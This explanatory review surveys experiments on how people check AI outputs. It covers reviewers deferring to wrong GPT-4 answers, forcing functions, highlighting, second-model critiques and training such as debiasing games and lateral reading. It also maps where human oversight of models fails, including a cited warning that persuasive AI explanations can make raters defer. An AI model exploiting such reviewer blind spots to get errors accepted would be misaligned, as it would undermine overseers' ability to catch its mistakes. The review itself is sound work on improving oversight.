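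Suppose the accountant has time to check half of all summaries. Checking at random reaches 50% of the errors. After learning that amended leases account for 40% of the errors, the accountant checks all of those leases, which are 10% of the total, and spends the remaining time on a random 44% of the rest. This reaches 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.44, or about 67% of the errors. Then a new model arrives that handles amendments well, and amended leases' share of the errors drops from 40% to 5%. The same checks now reach 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.44, or about 47%.

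An outdated lesson therefore lowers the share of errors the accountant reaches by only three percentage points compared with random checking, provided that the accountant keeps checking other summaries. An accountant who checked only amended leases would now reach 5% of the errors. The random checks are also the only way for the accountant to notice that the errors have moved.

People can adjust to a model fairly quickly if someone tells them when it is wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds their reliance on the model roughly matched its accuracy. According to the paper, such feedback may be rare in practice, because people mostly ask a model about things they don't know. A company could supply it by giving reviewers a new batch of outputs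 with known errors whenever the model changes, much as the Berlin researchers let their aid fail during practice.

### When research supports the wrong answer

If training succeeded completely, reviewers would investigate every output before accepting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, created roughly this situation without training, by making research part of the job. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers. The subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

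For every question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they had been told was usually but not always right, and gave their estimate again. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

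GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants finished with the right answer 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, which is no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it.

Researching GPT-4's answer raised participants' confidence in it on average, even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

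Taken alone, this reasoning isn't foolish. Suppose that 75% of answers are right, and that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right goes up:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.81

So a careful person should be slightly more confident after an unsuccessful search. Among the wrong answers, however, confidence falls from 75% to zero for 30% of them and rises to 81% for the other 70%, which averages about 57%. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will therefore lose confidence in wrong answers overall, even if the search fails to expose many of them.

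Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues gained confidence in GPT-4's answers. They may have given too much weight to finding no contrary evidence, or counted support for any part of GPT-4's argument as support for its conclusion. Recchia and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind and call it confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and prefer information that fits what one already believes.

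The experiment can't rule out other explanations, because no participant researched the questions without having seen GPT-4's answer. Laypeople's web searches may be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Some participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first, then gradually trusted it more over the weeks. Experts reviewing cases in their own field might do much better.

GPT-4's research questions were meant to help with this problem but didn't. In the first of two waves of participants, people who received them did significantly worse than those who didn't, although the difference disappeared in the second wave. Specialists who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A reviewer who follows a model's suggestions for checking its answer may open many independent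 sources and still search only where the model suggested.

Citations raise a similar difficulty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone, then answered them again after seeing a language model's answer. They also said whether the sources it cited supported that answer. When the physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if they saw no support in the sources and 77% if they did. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer 8% of the time if they saw no support and 65% if they did.

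When physicians found support for the model's answer, they were thus more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, and the increase was larger for wrong answers. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already leaning towards the model's answer may have read the sources more generously, which would also be confirmation bias, but at an earlier stage.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model answered exam questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average against 5.6), and people who exchanged none did best. This counts against reading the experiment as evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

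Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. If people know 20% of the answers for certain and the model gets 75% of the rest right, the pair will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%. The pair beats the model without anyone finding an error by checking. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its reviewers know, so a good joint score is weak evidence that the person can review the model.

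Like the raters who tested programs, Recchia and colleagues' participants were already checking and needed a better way to do it. They could research the question instead of the model's answer, in line with Friedman's view that suspended judgment is directed at a question. An accountant who instead checks a lease summary by searching the lease for "60 days" may find the phrase in a clause about repairs and take the summary as confirmed. Reviewers may find it hard to put the model's answer out of mind, since *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that even physicians defer more when they see an AI's suggestion before forming their own view. None of these experiments taught people to research the question instead of the answer, so the effect on missed errors and false alarms is unknown.

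## Changing the review task instead of the reviewer

An employer who wants the accountant to look up the notice period before reading the AI's summary can hide the summary until the accountant has typed in an answer. This is the main alternative to training. It prevents the accountant from accepting the summary before answering, whereas a trained reviewer still has to remember to suspend judgment on the four-hundredth summary of the month.

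Medicine already had devices of this kind, such as checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. Psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision and push the person to think it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced them to decisions made with AI. It cites studies of diagnosis in which they worked better than courses that warn clinicians about bias in advance.

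### Thinking before the answer appears

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, with a short explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

Some designs showed the suggestion immediately, and three held it back. In one, people made their own choice first and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Someone who already has an answer in mind may notice that the AI's answer is different and look for the reason. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

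| Choice of ingredient to replace | AI shown immediately | AI held back | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right (estimated) | 72% | 67% | – |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The estimates in the third row follow from the other figures and suggest that holding back the AI's answer led people to reject more wrong suggestions and slightly more right ones, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. By a rough estimate that counts any departure from the AI's choice as a rejection, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, a small gain in discrimination. People with no AI still did much better than either group on the meals that the AI got wrong.

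The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues warn of a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. The average differences in liking and trust between designs were small enough to be due to chance. The added time is clearer, since a reviewer with 100 outputs a day would spend 50 minutes on 30-second waits.

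Delay also gives people time to think without directing their attention to anything in particular. A more demanding approach is to have them answer a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans had a plausible flaw, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

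People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, and judged the drafts more accurately overall. But in these comparisons, none of the exercises did significantly better than doing no exercise. In the paper's adjusted analysis, by contrast, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group that did no exercise. Flawed drafts were also easier to judge than sound ones in that analysis, which contradicts the raw figures, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. The experiment so far doesn't settle whether the questions help.

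Participants didn't report a higher overall workload with the exercises. They rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't measurably improve their judgments. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues saw that the questions prompted participants to go back to the source document, which some had barely looked at before. This is probably the most useful thing a forcing question can do. The word "Verify" in Skitka's simulator had no effect, and it gave students nothing in particular to look for.

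### Highlighting doubtful passages

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so a program can highlight the words that had a low probability for the reviewer to check first. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) describes a study in which people used a language model to research cars. Highlighting more than doubled their accuracy, mostly on questions where the model had made a mistake, and didn't make the tool less pleasant to use.

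The same method didn't help programmers reviewing suggested code. They finished faster, and their code did better on tests, when the highlighting instead marked the parts that a programmer would probably need to edit. An unlikely word isn't necessarily wrong. For example, a program may have many acceptable names for a variable but only one correct formula.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on coloured highlights that slow readers down. People kept skimming when the highlights interrupted them too rarely, and found the task a burden when they were interrupted too often.

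Highlighting is least suited to the errors that are hardest to find by reading. If the model gave "60 days" a high probability because it is a common notice period, the program leaves it unmarked. The program also can't mark a missing file, because there is no word to highlight. Reviewers may treat unmarked text as safe, which would be another form of automation bias. The accuracy figures don't show whether highlighting improved discrimination.

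### Requiring a correction

Some review tools require reviewers who object to an output to give a reason or supply the right answer. This could make them look at the evidence more closely, but it also makes objecting more work than accepting.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. The analysis covers the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

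People who had to type a correction objected less often. They missed more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. So the requirement mainly changed response bias, by making people more reluctant to object. The cost-benefit rule for checking would predict this if objecting takes effort, although someone who can't find a better figure may also have good reason to drop an objection.

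The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, because people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correction took more effort. That is accurate but omits that they also raised fewer false alarms. A tool could avoid favouring either answer by requiring the same work for both. For example, it could require the accountant to enter the notice period and its clause number before accepting or rejecting the summary. Beck and colleagues didn't test such a design.

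They also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on later judgments. The Berlin students, by contrast, made fewer errors after an early false diagnosis. A likely reason is that the Berlin simulation let students discover that the diagnosis was wrong, while the people checking emissions got no feedback on the early figures.

They caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules printed on the screen. Much of what they missed had little to do with effort, and a typing requirement can't help much if people don't understand the rule.

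### Pay and feedback

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. The participants may already have been trying their best, or the chance of winning such a small bonus may not have been worth extra effort.

Experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) had a much more encouraging result. The paper uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. They secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a brief explanation either way.

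In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

A later experiment with 450 people tested a remedy. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

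| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved a puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The values of d′ and c are calculated from the first two rows, which cover only the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. People rejected wrong advice more often and correct advice less often, so their discrimination clearly improved.

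People given pay and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong advice. They also became much better at solving puzzles without the chatbot, which suggests that pay and feedback made them think harder about the puzzles in general. In both groups, people did worse with wrong advice from the chatbot than with no chatbot. The difference was about 12 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them, though each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot. So pay and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice.

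Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so either could explain the result. Feedback is harder to provide at work than pay, although an employer could provide both for errors it had planted.

### Help from a second model

A second model can look for mistakes in the first model's output. Model-written critiques helped OpenAI's contractors find more of the flaws planted in summaries. But a critique is also AI output, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might defer to it.

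Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of a second model's help cause this problem. They built an assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and judged whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. Online raters then judged the sentences after being shown different parts of the assistant's work. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason not to defer to it.

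Seeing only the search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. Their accuracy on sentences it had judged incorrectly was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they were about 85% accurate when it was right but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence therefore improved raters' judgment without making them generally more trusting or suspicious.

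Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt, possibly because raters ignored them. Passi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two-sided explanations helped people when a one-sided explanation was wrong. But according to Jain and colleagues, such explanations can also lead people to reject correct advice more often.

The benefit of showing raters only the evidence didn't last. When Jain and colleagues ran further tests with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An aid that helps new reviewers may therefore hinder experienced ones.

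A more radical change is to stop asking people to review outputs the AI is confident about. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recommend this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, based on an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, and some saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When that estimate was close to 0% or 100%, participants put in less effort, but they also followed it less than they should have, and were less accurate than if they had simply adopted the AI's answer.

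These two findings can both be true. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when it is very confident, and a person who has barely investigated overrules it at random in one case out of ten. The person will be right in 86% of cases (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Agarwal and colleagues trace most of the problem to people's overconfidence in what they already knew, rather than to distrust of the AI. Teaching these people to reject more of the AI's answers would have made them less accurate. Suspending judgment might have helped them, if they had also suspended it on their own first impressions.

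In the best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues found, the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate in the remaining cases added almost nothing. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the older GPT-4o, even this arrangement would barely beat leaving everything to the AI.

Jain and colleagues also got better results by sending only the uncertain sentences to people. However, this approach has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to catch subtle errors. By their figures, the assistant misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people would review. Nobody would review the other 125, more than half of the errors. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases would at least show how common such errors are.

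### Whether the effect outlasts the device

A device that leaves people with a habit of checking is a form of training, and an employer could remove it after a few weeks. None of these experiments took a device away and tested the same people days or weeks later, so nobody knows whether any of the devices builds that habit. People might learn to look for evidence first, but they might equally learn to look only when required to, or to click through a familiar question without thinking, as can happen with the approval prompts in coding agents.

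The closest test, *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week in a single session, using summaries of four sources. One group had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. A second had a chatbot that only guided them until their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument, after which it would write text. A third got the full chatbot after a similar delay, whatever they had written, and a fourth had no AI.

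Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Four of the passages were flawed. Across all groups, people correctly identified only 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages they saw (49%), even though the sources were available. Those who had first had to write an argument identified errors about as accurately as the group with the matched delay, but took less time.

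This isn't much evidence of a checking habit. Writing their own arguments may have taught people what was in the sources, which would make the passages quicker to judge without affecting how they review anything else. They also reported more effort than people with the ordinary chatbot and spent longer on the essay, so their total time was about the same despite the quicker judging. Su and colleagues recruited the matched-delay group later than the others, so the comparison with that group wasn't fully randomised.

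Few experiments on devices and training use similar tasks and measures, so it is hard to say which works better. The two most similar are Shaw and Nave's experiment and the Estonian trial of a short lesson on ChatGPT's limits. In both, people decided whether to accept chatbot answers to puzzles, and about half of the answers were wrong. Pay and feedback raised d′ substantially in Shaw and Nave's experiment, while there was no sign that the Estonian lesson improved it. But the two studies had different participants, and the Estonian trial was very small. At most, the comparison suggests that pay and feedback help more than a few minutes of reading.

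In a loose comparison across two studies, forcing designs did no better than briefings. Skitka's longest briefing cut commission errors by about a third, and Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs cut them by about a quarter. But the comparison may mean little, because Skitka's participants read gauges and Buçinca's judged plates of food, which are very different tasks.

The most successful method, which combined pay with feedback, is also the one most like training. Shaw and Nave told participants after each answer whether it was right. This resembles the Berlin students' practice with a failing aid, except that the feedback came during the test itself. An employer could check whether the method leaves a habit by stopping the pay and feedback after a few weeks while continuing to plant errors.

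## Debiasing and inoculation trials

Researchers have followed up some short courses in judgment for two or three months, compared with two days for the French chatbot workshop. The courses taught people to notice biases in their own thinking, to recognise manipulative writing, or to leave a web page and find out who was behind it. Although they weren't about AI, they offer some evidence on whether lessons in judgment last and whether people apply them to material they haven't practised on.

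### Games and videos about bias

Debiasing training tries to reduce a systematic error in people's judgment. The most relevant error for reviewers is confirmation bias, which may explain why the freelancers who researched GPT-4's wrong answers became more confident in them. A full course names the bias, explains which way it skews judgment, shows each person how biased their own answers were, and has them practise a better method.

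Suppose a cook changes several ingredients in a cake, including replacing the sugar with honey, and credits the honey when the cake turns out well. The course teaches the cook to test this by going back to sugar and keeping the other changes, rather than by the more obvious method of baking with honey again, because the cake with sugar could show that the honey made no difference.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), a study funded by an American intelligence agency, compared two kinds of debiasing training. People either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and how to counter them, but only the game gave personal feedback and practice. The first experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and 243 people completed the training. The second covered three different biases with 238 people. Everyone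 took a test of bias before the training, straight after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later.

| Fall in average bias score | Straight after | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

These are large effects for such short courses. But there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. About a fifth of the participants skipped the final test. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, although the game took twice as long and taught extra rules of logic.

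In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases straight after training, against 59 for those who played the game, but the viewers' own answers were more biased. An employer who compares courses using a quiz about bias could therefore pick the less effective one.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred to forms of confirmation bias the game did not teach. Their test covered six forms, three of which the game taught. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the other three. However, the game may also have taught one of those, a card puzzle about testing a rule, because a later paper on the same game lists that puzzle among the things it teaches.

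### An unannounced test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a stronger test of transfer. Business students in Paris played the game, and the researchers measured its effect through an assignment in one of the students' ordinary courses. Nobody told the students that the two were connected.

The assignment put each student in charge of a racing team that had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The researchers modelled it on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only someone who compared the two would see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

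In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the debiasing game made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The paper's original abstract described the trained students as 29% less likely to choose wrongly. The current abstract gives 19%, which matches these percentages.

Students chose their own training sessions, so the keener ones may have gone first. Sellier and colleagues tested this by comparing students who trained within a day before or after the assignment. Among these 50 students, 50% of those who trained before the assignment raced, compared with 86% of those who trained after it. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though the sample is small.

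In their written answers, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 versus 2.07 on average), but not reliably more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They also paid no more attention to temperature. They may have become less eager to build a case for racing without getting better at finding evidence against it, which is a skill reviewers need.

The assignment also had only one version, in which the bold choice was wrong, so a course that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident, but that their lower confidence didn't explain their choices. A more direct test would add a second case in which racing was the right decision, just as a test of reviewers has to include correct outputs.

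Psychologists have long doubted that this kind of training transfers. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, best known for his work on biases, suggested that people would correct a bias only when something reminded them of it. The Paris students had no reminder, which counts against that view. But this was a single field experiment, and researchers still need to repeat it in other settings, as PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes.

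### Inoculation against manipulation

Inoculation, also called prebunking, focuses on misleading material rather than the reader's habits. It warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of a misleading technique, and explains what is wrong with it. The name comes from a comparison with vaccines.

In Bad News, the best-known inoculation game, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, including using emotional language, promoting conspiracy theories and impersonating people through fake accounts. More than a million people have played it. A similar game, Go Viral!, covers misinformation about COVID-19.

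Early trials were encouraging. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned people to play the game Bad News or join a control group. Playing lowered the reliability ratings people gave misleading posts, which differed from those in the game, by 0.60 standard deviations. Players of a vaccine game also became better at telling misinformation from other content in three randomised trials with 2,326 people, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*.

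Participants may rate misleading posts lower only because they have become more distrustful in general, and their ratings of true posts would show this. But in two experiments by Maertens and colleagues on the game Bad News, each test had 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and the main analysis left out the true ones.

### Better judgment or more distrust?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on the two games, this time including the true headlines. People had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could calculate how well the ratings separated true from false across every possible cut-off. The resulting score runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Like d′, it measures discrimination, but it doesn't assume that both kinds of headline follow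 bell curves with the same spread.

After the games, discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 in the control groups, and the difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Distrust of all headlines rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The original papers reported that ratings fell more for false headlines than for true ones, and presented this as a sign of better judgment. But greater distrust of all headlines can produce the same pattern. Suppose people accept 93.3% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, which is a d′ of 1.5. If they raise their standard of evidence by half a standard deviation, they accept 84.1% of the true headlines and 30.9% of the false ones. Acceptance falls about twice as much for false headlines, although d′ is still 1.5.

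Researchers who favour inoculation have replied in two ways. One was to improve the game. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) accepted that games might affect how people judge real news and added exercises with feedback. In their largest experiment, with 2,558 people, distrust rose by 0.35 among those who only played Bad News and by 0.16 among those who also did the exercises. Discrimination improved by just 0.06 with the exercises and didn't improve without them.

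The other reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more distrustful.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people quicker to call news false but no better at telling which news was false. Feedback and lessons about bias had no significant effect on either measure, while paying people for accuracy improved discrimination without adding distrust. (This may bear on Shaw and Nave's experiment, which combined pay with feedback and couldn't say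 which had helped.)

These analyses differ partly because they cover different studies. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the 33 experiments came from one extended research group, so a flaw in the group's usual method could affect all of them. The analysis of 30 experiments covers many kinds of training, including media-literacy lessons and writing letters to elders, so its total of 30,530 participants overstates its evidence on inoculation.

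The two studies conflict less about discrimination than they seem to. The gain of 0.08 that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so their analysis can't rule out a modest improvement. Simchon and colleagues had 37,000 participants, so they could detect a much smaller one. The real disagreement is about distrust. Leder and colleagues, themselves inoculation researchers, found that the game by itself made people more distrustful, which supports the critics.

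The choice of test material also affects results. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) explain in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that researchers have mainly chosen misleading posts for their use of a technique from the game, and that some of those posts may be partly true. Spotting emotional language is a real skill, but someone who learns it will do better on a test in which the misleading posts are the emotional ones, even if they are no better at telling true from false.

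Individual headlines can distort a result when a test uses only a few. An Indian study of 1,002 people by Iyengar and colleagues found a sizeable improvement after the Bad News game, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterward. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller one.

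Seabrooke and colleagues may understate one of the favourable results. Discrimination among 516 Swedish pupils rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues call this rise negligible, at 0.06 standard deviations, but that figure would require an impossibly wide spread of scores. With the standard deviation of 0.18 that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give for players of Go Viral!, the rise would be about 0.2 standard deviations. That is still small, and the Swedish study had no control group.

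Some very large reviews can't show whether these interventions improve people's judgment or only make them more distrustful. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people, but it measures only how credible they find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it, and greater distrust would lower both.

### Leaving the page

Lateral reading is the civilian skill closest to suspending judgment until one has checked. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described it after watching historians, students and professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and judged it by features such as its logo and layout. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and looked up the organisation behind the site. They reached sounder conclusions in much less time.

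Ordinary students can learn to check online information before judging it. In a 2022 study by Wineburg, McGrew and their colleagues, teachers across an American school district gave 271 high-school students six 50-minute lessons. These students improved more at judging online content than 228 students in matched classes without the lessons. Brodsky and colleagues (2021) found similar results in a college civics course. The 136 students who learned lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it, were more likely than 94 others to do so and to judge correctly whether the information was trustworthy.

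Both studies compared whole classes, so differences between teachers or classes may explain some of the gain. But Brodsky's students changed their behavior as well as their conclusions. Bad News gives players no practice in looking things up, and the Paris students had all the evidence in front of them.

Leaving a page to check its claims elsewhere isn't always enough. In a series of experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online for information about recent news articles made people more likely to believe the false ones. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, and searches that reused an article's headline tended to return more of those. An accountant who checks an AI's answer about a lease by searching the lease for the answer's own wording, such as "60 days", makes the same kind of mistake. Lateral reading courses try to prevent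 it by teaching people which results to open and whom to trust, and those lessons may matter as much as the habit of leaving the page.

### How long the effects last

Debiasing games have the best record in these trials. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, players kept about three-quarters of their overall improvement for eight weeks without further training, but only about half of their improvement on confirmation bias. In Paris, 57% of students who had played up to 11 days before the assignment chose wrongly, compared with 63% of those who had played six or seven weeks before. That difference could be due to chance, but the second group was so small that the study could also have missed some fading of the effect.

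Inoculation seems to fade faster when nothing refreshes it. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues, the game Bad News still affected participants' headline ratings after 13 weeks, but they had also rated the same headlines one and five weeks after playing. In another experiment, with no test in between, the effect was negligible after nine weeks. The extra tests apparently worked as booster sessions.

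Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the 13-week experiment and found that players had stayed more distrustful but had never become better at telling true from false. The boosters preserved this distrust because a booster can only maintain what the first lesson taught.

A longer first course doesn't necessarily help either. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports that the effect of one brief session lasted seven days, while the effect of a five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up test. These were separate studies, so comparing them doesn't show that the longer course was worse.

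Brodsky and colleagues said that researchers still needed to find out whether gains in lateral reading last. Reviewers' work may reinforce the training, since every output is another chance to practise. It could also weaken the habit of checking, because most checks will find nothing wrong.

### When most of the material is true

Becoming more suspicious improves people's scores on a test made up mostly of false headlines. But most of a good model's outputs are correct, so more suspicion can lead reviewers to reject many correct ones. If the people in the earlier example, who became more distrustful but no better at judging, reviewed 1,000 outputs of which 50 were wrong, they would catch about 10 more errors than before and reject about 87 more correct outputs. Seabrooke and colleagues make the same objection to using Bad News widely, because most of the news people see is true.

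Lateral reading should do better on mostly correct material, since looking something up can show that a page is reliable or unreliable. Its main drawback there is the time spent checking pages that turn out to be fine. The effect of debiasing is harder to predict, because the Paris assignment had no version in which the students' first inclination was right.

### What would help with a fluent error

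Inoculation teaches people to react to emotional language, conspiracy theories and attacks on opponents. An ordinary model error, such as the false sentence "the notice period is 60 days", has none of these features. A reviewer trained to look for them might even be reassured by their absence. The training could help with propaganda that someone has prompted a model to write, but few reviewers work mainly on such outputs.

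Debiasing is relevant once a reviewer starts to check. A developer who has learned to look for contrary evidence would ask how the new database would look if the transfer had missed a file, and then count the records from each source. But this only helps if the developer checks at all. The Paris students' written answers also leave some doubt about whether the game teaches people to find contrary evidence or only to argue less for their first choice.

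The most useful habit reviewers can take from lateral reading is to leave the text before they are persuaded by it. Asking "who is behind this?", as lateral readers usually do, is less useful because every output from a model has the same source. It does work for citations, where a reviewer can find out whether the cited paper exists and who published it. With the lease summary, the accountant already knows to trust the lease itself and has to check the lease's notice terms.

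Another possibility is practice with feedback, which researchers have tried on AI-generated material. People judge many examples and learn each time whether they were right, without being taught any rules. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, this markedly improved people's ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) compared such practice with the game Bad News and with no training in 282 people. Afterwards, however, the groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones.

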